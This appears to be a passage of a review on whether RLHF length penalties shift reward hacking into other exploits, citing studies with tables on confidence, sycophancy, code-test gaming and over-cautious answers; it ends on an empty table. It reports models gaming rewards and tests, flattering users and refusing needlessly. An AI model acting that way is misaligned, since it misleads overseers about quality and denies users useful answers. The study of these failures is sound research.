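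These signs give rough predictions for real controls at fixed β. Longer answers have more room for lists, so a length control should reduce lists unless something else changes. Hedging adds words, so confidence should rise. Lamparth and colleagues measured sycophancy in 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the author were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for model and prompt, so a length control should make sycophancy more common. In their GRPO runs, verbalized confidence did rise under a length penalty, but sycophancy did not change significantly. The correlation between length and sycophancy in those eight models may not match the one in the model they trained.

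### A fixed KL weight or a fixed KL budget

With β fixed, removing a source of reward usually leaves the policy closer to its starting model. Developers can instead fix the KL divergence from that model and adjust β to reach it. Lamparth and colleagues define their outcomes at fixed β. The calculations below extend their formula to a fixed KL divergence and, like the earlier ones, are illustrations.

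If the reward has three independent features, with weight 2 on length and weight 1 each on confidence and genuine quality, the optimal policy at β = 1 shifts them by 2, 1 and 1 standard deviations. In this setting, the KL divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts, (4 + 1 + 1) / 2 = 3.

Removing the length reward at fixed β leaves the confidence and quality shifts at 1 and lowers the divergence to 1. If the divergence budget is instead fixed at 3, β has to fall to about 0.58, and both shifts rise to about 1.73. The policy then exploits confidence more than before, but its answers are also better. Judges might well prefer them, so a higher win rate would not rule out migration.

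The difference is even clearer in the earlier example with only length and confidence.

| Correlation | Confidence before the control | After, with β fixed | After, with the KL budget fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.73 |

With a fixed budget, removing the other rewarded feature raises confidence unless the two are perfectly correlated. Once confidence is the only feature left in the reward, the best policy reaches the highest average confidence possible within the budget, which can't be lower than before. If several features remain, their combined reward can't fall, although one of them may.

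Some common procedures behave like a fixed KL budget. PPO implementations often divide rewards by their running standard deviation, which Lamparth and colleagues note changes the effective β. In the Gaussian example, this division keeps the KL divergence exactly the same before and after the control. Best-of-N does the same for any reward model, because its divergence from the starting model is ln N − (N − 1)/N as long as no two answers tie, or about 1.2 for N = 8. A best-of-N test can therefore show migration that wouldn't happen in training at fixed β. By contrast, the DPO runs with a length term stayed much closer to their starting model than the uncontrolled runs, which looks more like a fixed β.

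However, removing a feature can also increase the spread of scores. Lamparth and colleagues give a case in which length has weight 0.5, two other features have weight 1, and length correlates with them at −0.6 and −0.4. Removing length raises the variance of the scores from 1.25 to 2, because length had been partly cancelling the other two. Standardizing rewards would then weaken the incentive for those two features. They propose rescaling the corrected reward to the original reward's spread, so that any remaining change comes from removing the feature and not from a change of scale.

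### Why audit-set scores can't settle it

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on an audit set before they train with it. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every audit answer.

The proof consists of four cases with the same audit set, reward model and correction. The reward model adds up three features, which vary independently on the audit set and can be read as length, confidence and quality. The correction removes length. The cases differ only in how strongly length correlates with the other two features in the starting model's answers. The table gives the changes at β = 1, using 0.1 for a correlation where the paper allows any small positive number.

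| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every audit score is identical in all four cases, yet the trained policies end up with all four outcomes.

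By the definitions used here, the harmful substitution in this proof is overcorrection, not migration. Confidence falls, and quality falls because longer answers from that starting model were slightly better. The theorem also covers migration. If the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5 instead of +0.5, confidence rises by 0.5 while quality still falls by 0.1, and the audit scores don't change.

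The theorem proves that such cases exist, not that audit scores are usually useless. It relies on an audit set whose answers differ from those of the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues point out that if the audit answers come from the starting model and β is known, a tester can predict the trained policy's feature averages without training it. The tester weights each audit answer by exp(score / β) and computes the averages, first with the original scores and then with the corrected ones.

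Reweighting works poorly when training moves the policy to answers that the starting model rarely writes. In the Gaussian example, if the policy shifts by one standard deviation, 10,000 reweighted answers carry about as much information as 3,700 ordinary ones. If it shifts by three standard deviations, they carry about as much as one ordinary answer. The method therefore fails under strong exploitation, which is the case a tester most needs to predict.

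Tests that only check which answer scores higher also can't detect changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the test result unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β. A correction usually changes the spread of scores, so it can strengthen or weaken optimization without affecting measured accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues cite earlier work in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

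The choice of audit set also affects the correction. In another worked case, the reward rises with length and also with the square of length, so its slope differs between short and long answers. An audit set centred on the starting model's average length gives a reliance of 1.0. One centred 1.5 standard deviations lower gives about −1.4, so the correction adds a reward for length. With the same reward model and starting model, correcting with the first audit set lowers quality and confidence, while correcting with the second raises both. The paper confirmed the formulas with simulated preferences, but not with a language model.

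### What measuring the trained policy adds

A companion theorem shows that researchers can tell the outcomes apart by measuring two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The proof is short because each outcome is defined by averages over the two policies' answers. Anyone who has those answers, their true quality and a list of spurious features can look up the outcome in the table. The theorem is mainly useful for specifying what to measure.

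Both theorems assume that scores and features are bounded, that no feature on the list duplicates a combination of the others, and that each feature can vary while the rest stay fixed. Lamparth and colleagues admit that this last condition often fails in language. A very short answer has little room for exclamation marks or list items, so their numbers can't vary independently of length. Confidence and sycophancy come closer to meeting the condition because neither is a count of items in the answer.

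True quality is harder to obtain than the theorem implies. Researchers have to use a substitute, such as accuracy on questions with known answers or the verdicts of fresh raters, which may have its own biases. A clean result shows only that none of the measured features moved, and the policy may have moved to one that nobody listed. Comparing averages also misses changes that cancel out, for example if half the answers become overconfident and the other half timid.

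Measurements from real runs are noisy, so Lamparth and colleagues replace "no change" with a tolerance based on the standard error. They report a shift if any feature changes by more than its tolerance, without adjusting for the number of features. If a study tracked ten independent features, none of which had moved, and used the usual 5% threshold for each, it would report at least one shift about 40% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues chose this rule because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution.

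Overcorrection can have two causes. The correction may be too large, in which case a smaller one does better. Or length may have carried real information, in which case a smaller correction only does less damage. A researcher can tell these apart by applying a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction and checking whether any of them beats the original reward. In the overcorrection row of the table above, none would, because quality falls in proportion to the size of the correction.

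### Is the next exploit the cheapest one?

The same formulas imply that the optimal policy under a KL penalty shifts all rewarded features at once, in contrast to the claim that training moves to the exploit with the next-smallest penalty. The penalty for shifting a feature grows with the square of the shift, so the first small shift on any rewarded feature adds almost no penalty. The policy stops shifting each feature when the reward for going further equals the extra penalty.

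In the example with weights 2, 1 and 1, a policy that used its whole KL budget on length would shift it by 2.45 standard deviations and get a reward of 4.9. The optimal policy gets 6 within the same budget by shifting all three features, so confidence is already one standard deviation up before anyone controls length. Removing the length reward at fixed β then unmasks confidence, which becomes the largest remaining exploit without growing.

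Removing the length reward doesn't necessarily raise the easiest remaining exploits the most. At fixed β, the feature that rises most is the one that most often goes with shorter answers, even if it earns little reward. With a fixed budget and independent features, every feature left in the reward, including genuine quality, rises by the same factor. The strongest remaining exploit then gains most in absolute terms, which is the closest the model comes to the claim that the next easiest exploit replaces length.

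In practice, features could still increase in some order, for reasons the optimum leaves out or only partly captures. One reason is saturation, where a feature stops earning more reward and further optimization can only raise the others. For example, verbalized confidence can't go above 100%, and the fitted curve in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* flattened at about 100 tokens.

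Limited exploration could have a similar effect. Suppose two features each add 2 to the reward, but one appears in half of the starting model's answers and the other in one answer per thousand. At β = 1, the optimal policy uses the common feature in 88% of answers and the rare one in 0.7%. At β = 0.25, the figures are over 99.9% and about 75%. So as optimization gets stronger, the rare exploit seems to appear after the common one. Training on sampled answers should delay it further, because fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers would contain the rare feature at the start, and the policy can't learn from answers it hasn't sampled.

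Short training runs could also make one exploit seem to come before another. If each feature approaches its optimum exponentially, and one changes ten times more slowly than length, that feature will have covered only about 10% of its eventual shift by the time length has covered 63%. A run stopped there would show mostly a length exploit, while a longer run would show both.

All three mechanisms would produce a sequence of exploits even without a length control. So if a second exploit appears later in training, or after a developer has both added a length penalty and lowered β, that is weak evidence that the penalty caused it. A length control could still change the order of exploits by changing which answers the policy samples. For example, a policy that writes shorter answers may hedge less often, giving training more blunt answers to reinforce.

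### The parallel with image classifiers

Image classifiers show a similar problem. According to Alavi, *A Whac-a-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) found that reducing a classifier's dependence on one shortcut increased its dependence on another. The paper's UrbanCars test uses pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object help predict the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a 2024 survey, also warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit others, possibly unknown ones, and that evaluations mostly check whether a model avoids known shortcuts.

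As the earlier example of weighted votes showed, part of this pattern can arise without any new dependence. Alavi analyses linear classifiers in two settings. With unlimited, imperfect data and ordinary logistic regression, removing one shortcut leaves the weights on the others unchanged. With noiseless data, the classifier converges to the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, and removing a shortcut changes the other weights only by a common factor. The first setting resembles a fixed β and the second a fixed KL budget. However, multiplying all of a classifier's weights by the same positive number doesn't change its decisions, while multiplying a reward does change the optimal policy.

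Both settings can still produce the kind of error seen in the voting example. Alavi tested this part of his theory on simulated numerical data, not on images. Across 19,200 combinations of removed shortcuts and groups of examples, it predicted the direction of the change in accuracy 99.4% of the time. His theory also shows that accuracy on the worst group never falls as a developer removes more shortcuts, so removal helps overall even when it lowers accuracy for one group. But these results assume complete removal. When he edited only half of the training examples, 35% of the predicted drops in accuracy occurred.

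His method for finding shortcuts may explain why exploits seem to appear one after another. Each round removes the shortcut that most affects the classifier's output, then retrains the classifier. In simulations, this removed shortcuts in order of strength 94% to 98% of the time. An observer might think the classifier was moving from one shortcut to the next, although it had relied on all of them from the start. Developers who fix the most visible fault in a chat assistant, release it and then look for the next fault could easily get the same impression.

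### Qualities the reward leaves out

A reward can also fail by omitting something people want. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several qualities and an agent whose reward includes only some of them, with limited resources forcing trade-offs between the qualities. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every omitted quality ends at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted quality, use the freed resources on a rewarded one and raise its score. A second theorem gives conditions under which continued optimization makes the person arbitrarily worse off. Roughly, pushing any quality far enough must eventually become impossible or not worth the resources, and at least one omitted quality must be able to fall very low.

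"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system with four qualities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The person values their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose no quality can go below zero, the reward includes only revenue and engagement, and the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total value of 16. As it shifts resources to the two rewarded qualities, the total peaks at 20, when all four equal 5. It ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

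A length control can create this kind of trade-off in a chat assistant, because unrewarded caveats then use tokens that could earn reward elsewhere. But the theorem assumes complete optimization, and a KL penalty stops the policy well short of that, so the policy would probably lose only some of its caveats.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a person who keeps revising the reward. If the agent never wastes resources, and each revised reward covers the qualities that currently bring the most value per unit of resource, small enough steps are guaranteed to improve the person's situation. If the reward can cover at most J qualities, the guarantee lasts until the J + 1 most valuable qualities are all worth the same per unit of resource. Without the assumption that the agent never wastes resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the agent off immediately.

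In theory, developers can therefore make steady progress by fixing one exploit after another, if they know which qualities matter most at each stage and retrain in small steps. Lamparth and colleagues worry about what happens when developers lack that knowledge, because a correction can then move a bias elsewhere and leave it for the next correction to fix.

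## Training runs that look for a replacement exploit

Very few studies compare policies trained with and without a length control and also measure features that the control doesn't target. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections for reward bias and found that none had been evaluated with enough data on off-target features to rule out a replacement exploit. Thirteen of the 30 evaluations didn't measure whether the trained policy's answers improved, and none measured how confident the answers were, although a length control is likely to affect confidence.

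### A length penalty and stated confidence

Their own experiment is the closest so far to a direct test. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with GRPO for 600 steps on general-purpose prompts, using rewards from a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. They subtracted a penalty of λ points per 100 tokens from each score, with λ set to 0 (the baseline without length control), 4 or 8, and ran each setting with four random seeds.

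They then tested the policies on tasks that were not about length. On 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, the model gave its best guess and the probability that the guess was right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the guess matched the known answer. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the model replied with a single letter. In the sycophancy test, a user questioned the model's answer, and the researchers counted how often the model changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

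| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

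Lamparth and colleagues classify the result at λ = 8 as harmful substitution. On their reading, the policy could no longer gain reward from length, so training pushed it towards confidence, which reward models tend to score well, and its factual answers got worse. Policies trained with RLHF but no penalty matched the starting model on confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. The steady MMLU score suggests the model kept its general knowledge.

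The lengths fit this account less well, because there was hardly any length exploit to replace. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, or 6%, whereas PPO more than doubled answer length in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT runs. Lamparth and colleagues cut off answers at 256 tokens during training, which left the policy little room to write more.

The milder penalty, λ = 4, returned answers to about their starting length, removing what exploit there was. Changes in confidence and accuracy were within the margin of error. Clear damage appeared only at λ = 8, where answers were 22 tokens shorter than the starting model's. Lamparth and colleagues see λ = 4 as a halfway point and suspect that four seeds were too few to detect the effect. The data fit that view, but they fit equally well with the view that the penalty does harm only once it rewards brevity.

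The Gaussian example in the previous section implies that a reward for brevity can make the policy sound more confident even when the reward model ignores confidence, as long as the starting model's short answers contain fewer hedges. To distinguish this from a reward for confidence itself, researchers could check whether the reward model scores confident answers higher than hedged answers of the same length to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues expect this test to confirm their reading, but they haven't run it.

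The link is also indirect because the training prompts are general requests, few of which would ask for a probability, so training had few opportunities to reward high probabilities directly. If training did favour confidence, it probably favoured assertive wording, which then carried over to the probabilities the model stated on TriviaQA.

### How much of the damage was overconfidence

Overconfidence grew mostly because accuracy fell. Without the penalty, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points (80% against 56%). At λ = 8 the gap was 43 points (84% against 41%). Of the 19-point increase, 15 points came from the fall in accuracy and 4 from the rise in confidence.

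That pattern looks more like overcorrection than a new exploit, but the results don't show how the accuracy was lost. At λ = 8, the margin of error spans 29% to 52%. With 1,000 questions per run, sampling alone would give a single policy a margin of about three points either way. The four seeds must therefore have produced very different policies, and one or two bad runs may account for much of the average drop.

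The policy may also have declined to answer more often. Lamparth and colleagues didn't count refusals, but they consider them an unlikely explanation, partly because the judge compared each guess with a known correct answer. Such a judge would mark a refusal as wrong, so the comparison doesn't rule refusals out.

Their calibration figures may reflect something similar. Expected calibration error groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For the same set of answers, it can't be smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy. At λ = 8 the overall gap is 43 points, but the reported calibration error is 41, a difference too large to come from rounding. The researchers may have calculated the two figures slightly differently, or some answers may have omitted the guess or the probability, so that they lowered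 the accuracy figure but were left out of the calibration figure.

Earlier work doesn't settle the question either. Hosking and colleagues (2024), whom Lamparth and colleagues cite, found signs that RLHF makes answers more assertive even without a length penalty, although the models they compared also differed in other ways. If longer training raises confidence without a penalty, 600 steps may have been too few for the unpenalized policy to show it, and some of the difference between the runs might disappear with more training.

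The sycophancy results do not support migration. The policy abandoned correct answers 58% of the time without a penalty, then 65%, then 60%, with overlapping margins of error. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the starting model's rate of 65% left little room for an increase, but it could still have risen a long way. The test also measures something different from the flattery that goes with short answers in their Reddit data, so a policy could flatter more without abandoning more correct answers.

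This experiment is good evidence that a strong length penalty can damage answers in ways that a multiple-choice benchmark misses, but weaker evidence that an exploit changed form. It used only one dataset, one reward model and one policy. A better version would first let answers grow long without a penalty, then apply penalties that only bring them back to their starting length.

### Two published corrections under best-of-N

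A correction can also fail to remove the exploit it targets, which complicates any search for a replacement. Lamparth and colleagues showed this by testing two published corrections with best-of-N, using five reward models. They drew 64 answers per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter model and kept the answer each reward model scored highest. By the formula in the previous section, picking the best of 64 answers gives a KL divergence of about 3.2 from the starting model, compared with 1.2 for the best of eight.

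One correction was the fitted curve that Huang and colleagues subtract from scores. The other, which Fein and colleagues published in 2026, works inside the reward model. It averages the internal activations for long answers and for short answers to the same prompts, treats the difference between the two averages as a "length direction", and removes that direction before the model computes a score.

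On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the fitted curve lowered the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled answers to all prompts. The result was different for answers to the same prompt, which are the only answers best-of-N compares.

| Reward model | Correlation of length and score within prompts, no correction | With fitted curve | With length direction removed | Win rate with fitted curve | Win rate with length direction removed |
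|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Llama 8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The win rates adjust for length and compare each corrected choice with the same reward model's uncorrected one. After the fitted curve was subtracted, four of the five reward models preferred shorter answers to the same prompt, and three of those four had preferred longer ones before. This probably happened because the curve was fitted across prompts, a problem described in the previous section. As a made-up example, if scores rise by 0.3 per 100 tokens across all answers but by only 0.1 among answers to the same prompt, subtracting the curve leaves a penalty of 0.2 per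 100 tokens among answers to the same prompt.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the curve had the opposite effect and left all five reward models favouring longer answers. This may be because harder problems draw long solutions and low scores, so the pooled curve underestimates how much length raises the score. The Allen model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the length direction brought the correlations within each prompt close to zero on both sets and improved the win rate for every reward model except the Allen model.

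These tests don't show migration, because the researchers did not measure off-target features. The losses are also small, and the researchers ran the fitted curve at its default strength without tuning it for each reward model. The result still matters for migration studies, because a correction that turns a preference for long answers into a preference for short ones will also change any features that go with short answers. A researcher who saw only the near-zero pooled correlation would think the length incentive was gone, and might mistake any resulting change in tone for a new exploit.

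### Penalties written during training

The work that comes closest to filming one exploit after another doesn't start from a length penalty at all. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, built a system called Dynalize that writes new penalties while the policy trains. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their reward scores and looks for bad habits in the answers that scored above average. It may add one penalty to a list. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the whole list, and the reward becomes

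reward model's score − 0.5 × (number of penalties the answer triggers).

A penalty drops off the list once no answer in a batch triggers it, and it can return later. Another check rejects a proposed penalty if one on the list already covers the same behaviour.

The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks, clinical counselling and short-story writing. For each task, they compared a run with Dynalize against a run that used the reward model alone. They judged quality with two external benchmarks. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and the creative-writing benchmark is scored from 0 to 100.

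| | Counselling, reward model alone | Counselling, Dynalize | Stories, reward model alone | Stories, Dynalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best benchmark score during training | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average benchmark score, steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Average reward-model score, steps 150–200 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while the benchmark scores fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. The model that judged the benchmarks also wrote the penalties, so it may have favoured policies that avoided the behaviours those penalties targeted. Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same counselling conversations, and both also rated Dynalize much higher at the end.

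The list of penalties for counselling replies grew one at a time to 20. It gained a penalty for crediting patients with insights they hadn't expressed at step 5, long restatements of the patient's words at step 30, several questions in one reply at step 37, menus of options at step 97, and heavy use of dashes at step 152. At first glance, the policy seems to move to a new exploit whenever the researchers penalize the old one.

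### Did the later exploits exist earlier?

Baldo and colleagues scored the policy trained on the reward model alone, which had never faced a penalty, against all the penalties that Dynalize had found, including those from late in training. Over 90% of its counselling replies triggered at least one penalty, and the average reply triggered more than four. Replies from the Dynalize policy, which had faced all the penalties, averaged fewer than two. This is strong evidence against the idea that the penalties created these exploits.

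The habits also grew without any penalties. In the run on the reward model alone, the average number of triggers per reply nearly tripled during training, so it started at around one and a half. Some of the habits therefore came from the starting model, and training made them more common. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. It rose similarly under Dynalize until the penalty list included it. In the story-writing run without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of the run, whatever the prompt.

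The rule of one new penalty per proposal explains part of the order. Even if all 20 counselling habits had been present and obvious from the start, covering them would have taken at least 100 steps. It took 187, so the rule can't be the whole explanation. Between steps 117 and 152, several proposals in a row added nothing.

Much of the remaining delay probably comes from how habits are detected. The model that writes the penalties is given only 32 answers at a time, and it must find a habit in answers to at least two different prompts. It should therefore find common habits before rare ones, much as Alavi's procedure removed shortcuts in order of strength. Consistent with this, most of the late counselling penalties targeted infrequent habits that disappeared within a few steps. A habit could also have become more frequent during training for reasons unrelated to the penalties.

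The penalties also overlap. Five of the 20 counselling penalties, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, describe much the same habit of lecturing the patient on why a technique works or a symptom matters. Fourteen of the 20 are for padding or added length. In the story-writing run, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25 and again at step 45, and similar penalties were added at steps 30 and 50. Much of the apparent series of exploits is therefore the original length exploit recurring in more specific forms. Each penalty covered one way to pad an answer, and the reward model still seems to have rewarded the others.

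To show migration, the researchers would have to find a habit that became more common under Dynalize than in the unpenalized run. They compared only habits that ended up on the list, and the penalties make those habits less common. These results would not show a new exploit that the penalty-writing model missed, although the higher benchmark scores suggest that no serious one took over. The researchers also seem to have run each condition only once.

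### Retraining the reward model on the exploits

Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the counselling reward model. From the training answers, they built about 15,000 new comparisons. In each comparison, the preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter, and the rejected reply to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty. They added these to the original 30,000 comparisons and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.6%, against 78.5% for the original model.

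Benchmark scores for policies trained on the new reward model still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. When the researchers ran Dynalize again with this reward model, it found 15 penalties, which they describe as mostly different from the first set. They conclude that a policy is likely to find other exploits even after developers correct specific biases.

The two lists overlap more than that conclusion implies. At least eight of the 15 describe habits from the original list, including stacked questions, menus of options, long restatements, lectures on clinical rationale and interpretations that the patient never offered. Two more are similar to habits on that list. The simplest explanation for these is that the retraining failed to remove the old biases, which fits the unchanged accuracy.

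Five penalties do look new, and two of them target brevity instead of length. One covers replies of a word or two, such as "Night.", that end a conversation coldly, and the other covers brief, generic sign-offs. The new comparisons had mostly trained the reward model to score replies without padding higher, so it may have learned to score short replies too highly. Curt replies were probably uncommon before, because the original reward model had pushed replies to become longer.

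This is the best candidate for a real replacement exploit in the work on Dynalize, but the researchers didn't score the first run's policies against the new penalties. Overcorrection is also possible, because a one-word reply loses useful content along with the padding. A test could compare how often the reward-model-only policies from before and after the retraining write such replies.

### Over-cautious answers after a length penalty

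*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) reports an earlier case of reward hacking that continued despite a length penalty. It compares several versions of PPO, including one with a length penalty and one that limits energy loss in the model's final layer. In its examples, the length-penalized policy still hacked the reward to some extent, for instance by giving overly cautious answers. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the length-penalized runs used the same kind of fixed penalty as theirs, on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the win rate judged by GPT-4 still declined late in training.

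Lamparth and colleagues classify this as optimization pressure shifting to a feature that the penalty didn't target. The evidence fits at least as well with the penalty exposing an existing fault. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* gives examples of caution but doesn't count how often it occurs in the penalized and unpenalized policies. It also says that the penalized policy "remains susceptible", which suggests that the fault existed before the penalty.

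A length penalty could still plausibly make a model more cautious. Refusals are usually short, so the penalty raises their reward relative to long, careful answers. Lamparth and colleagues use the same mechanism to explain the opposite result, overconfidence. A length penalty seems able to favour either blunt claims or refusals, depending on what the starting model's short answers look like and what the reward model scores well, so the replacement exploit is hard to predict without measuring both.

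### When exploits rise and fall together

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that suppressing one exploit made others shrink, the opposite of what would happen if exploits replaced each other. They first trained a "Hacker", a policy rewarded for scoring highly without being caught, against an "Auditor", a classifier that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that an answer is genuine. Then, in ordinary training, they multiplied each reward by that probability raised to a power. With a power of 2, an answer rated 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its reward, and an answer rated 20% likely keeps 4%.

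The researchers trained separate Auditors on sycophancy, length and code gaming (passing software tests without solving the problem). They then measured all three exploits in policies trained with each Auditor.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy rate | Average length in tokens | Code-gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
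| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

Every Auditor reduced all three exploits. The one trained on length lowered sycophancy by 30 points, nearly as much as the one trained on sycophancy. Training a Hacker on one exploit also increased others. A Hacker trained only to game code had a sycophancy rate of 58.7%, up from 36.2% in the starting model, and one trained on sycophancy gamed code in 28.3% of cases, up from 4.2%.

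The Auditor's success doesn't show that a length penalty would also reduce sycophancy. The Auditor learns to recognize answers whose high scores look suspicious in the reward model's activations, and it reduces the whole reward for those answers. Long answers and sycophantic answers may look suspicious for similar reasons. A length penalty removes only the reward for length, so the reward for flattery remains.

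In the same experiments, Beigi and colleagues also trained policies with a method closer to a plain length control, ODIN's two-head reward model, which was originally designed to separate length from quality. On Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the sycophancy rate from 67.6% with ordinary PPO to 48.4%, with similar reductions on two other models. If the second head still tracked length, removing length from the reward also reduced sycophancy, but the result has no bearing on length if the researchers had retargeted that head at sycophancy. The policy's helpfulness score also fell from 79.2 to 67.2, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker training overall.

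Beigi and colleagues also report that sycophancy in the code-gaming Hacker grew faster once code gaming had levelled off. This resembles a move from one exploit to another, though no control caused it, and it matches the saturation effect from the previous section.

### Reward-model ensembles

An older approach does not require identifying the exploit. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues combined several reward models, hoping that the others would offset an error found in only one. They concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. In the helpfulness runs described earlier, lists became more common even when the policy trained on all five reward models combined. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share, and reward models trained on the same comparisons share many.

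One of Beigi and colleagues' baselines averaged several reward models, with the same partial success. On Llama 3.1 8B, this ensemble cut average length from 341 tokens to 219 and sycophancy from 67.6% to 49.8%, compared with 142 tokens and 34.1% for the starting model. The remaining exploits were weaker versions of those that ordinary PPO had produced. An ensemble doesn't target any particular feature, so it doesn't push the model from one exploit to another.

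### How quickly an exploit spreads

The claim that training turns to whichever remaining exploit is easiest to learn needs evidence about what makes an exploit easy to learn. Some comes from rubric-based training, in which a language model replaces the reward model and scores answers against a written list of criteria. These judges have their own biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) list length bias, self-praise and a flattering tone among the failures seen in practice in such systems. They credit a separate 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues with tracing failures to weak judges and rubric design.

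The researchers studied one bias at a time by building it into the reward. They added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's ordinary score whenever a second judge found a chosen pattern in the answer. The four patterns were particular words, blessing phrases, praise of the answer itself, and a specific layout. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on two sets of tasks, one on following instructions and one on health questions. Six of the eight combinations of pattern and task set led to reward hacking. For each of the six, they dated the start of the hacking to the step where the bonus and the pattern had both become clearly visible.

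| Task | Planted pattern | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio | Share of attempts in which the model could produce the pattern on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 100% |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 | 66% |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 95% |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 99% |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 100% |
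| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 95% |

The odds ratio compares how often a pattern appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the pattern was more common in good answers. Such patterns spread early, probably because training reinforced them along with the good answers. Self-praise was more common in bad answers and took more than 450 steps to spread.

Once hacking began, the pattern spread quickly in every run except with the planted layout, which the model could produce on request only 66% of the time. The share of answers with that layout took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. Wang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of producing a pattern limits how fast a policy can exploit it.

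These results support part of the "cheapest next exploit" claim and count against another part. An easy pattern does spread faster once training finds it, but ease doesn't determine which pattern comes first. The model could praise itself on request 95% of the time, yet it adopted the difficult layout much earlier than self-praise. Early on, whether a pattern tends to occur in good answers seems to matter more than how easy it is. A length control could therefore change which exploit appears first by changing which features tend to occur in the answers that training rewards.

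The evidence is thin. It comes from six successful runs on one small model, and the odds ratio was observed, not varied experimentally. Each run also contained only one planted pattern, so the patterns never competed. To test migration directly, researchers could use the same set-up to plant two bonuses, one of them for length, let the policy exploit both, and then remove the length bonus in half of the runs. They would know the exact reward for the remaining exploit and could see whether that exploit grew faster than in the runs that kept both bonuses.

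The table lists what each study compared.

| Study and control | Comparison without the control | Off-target features measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
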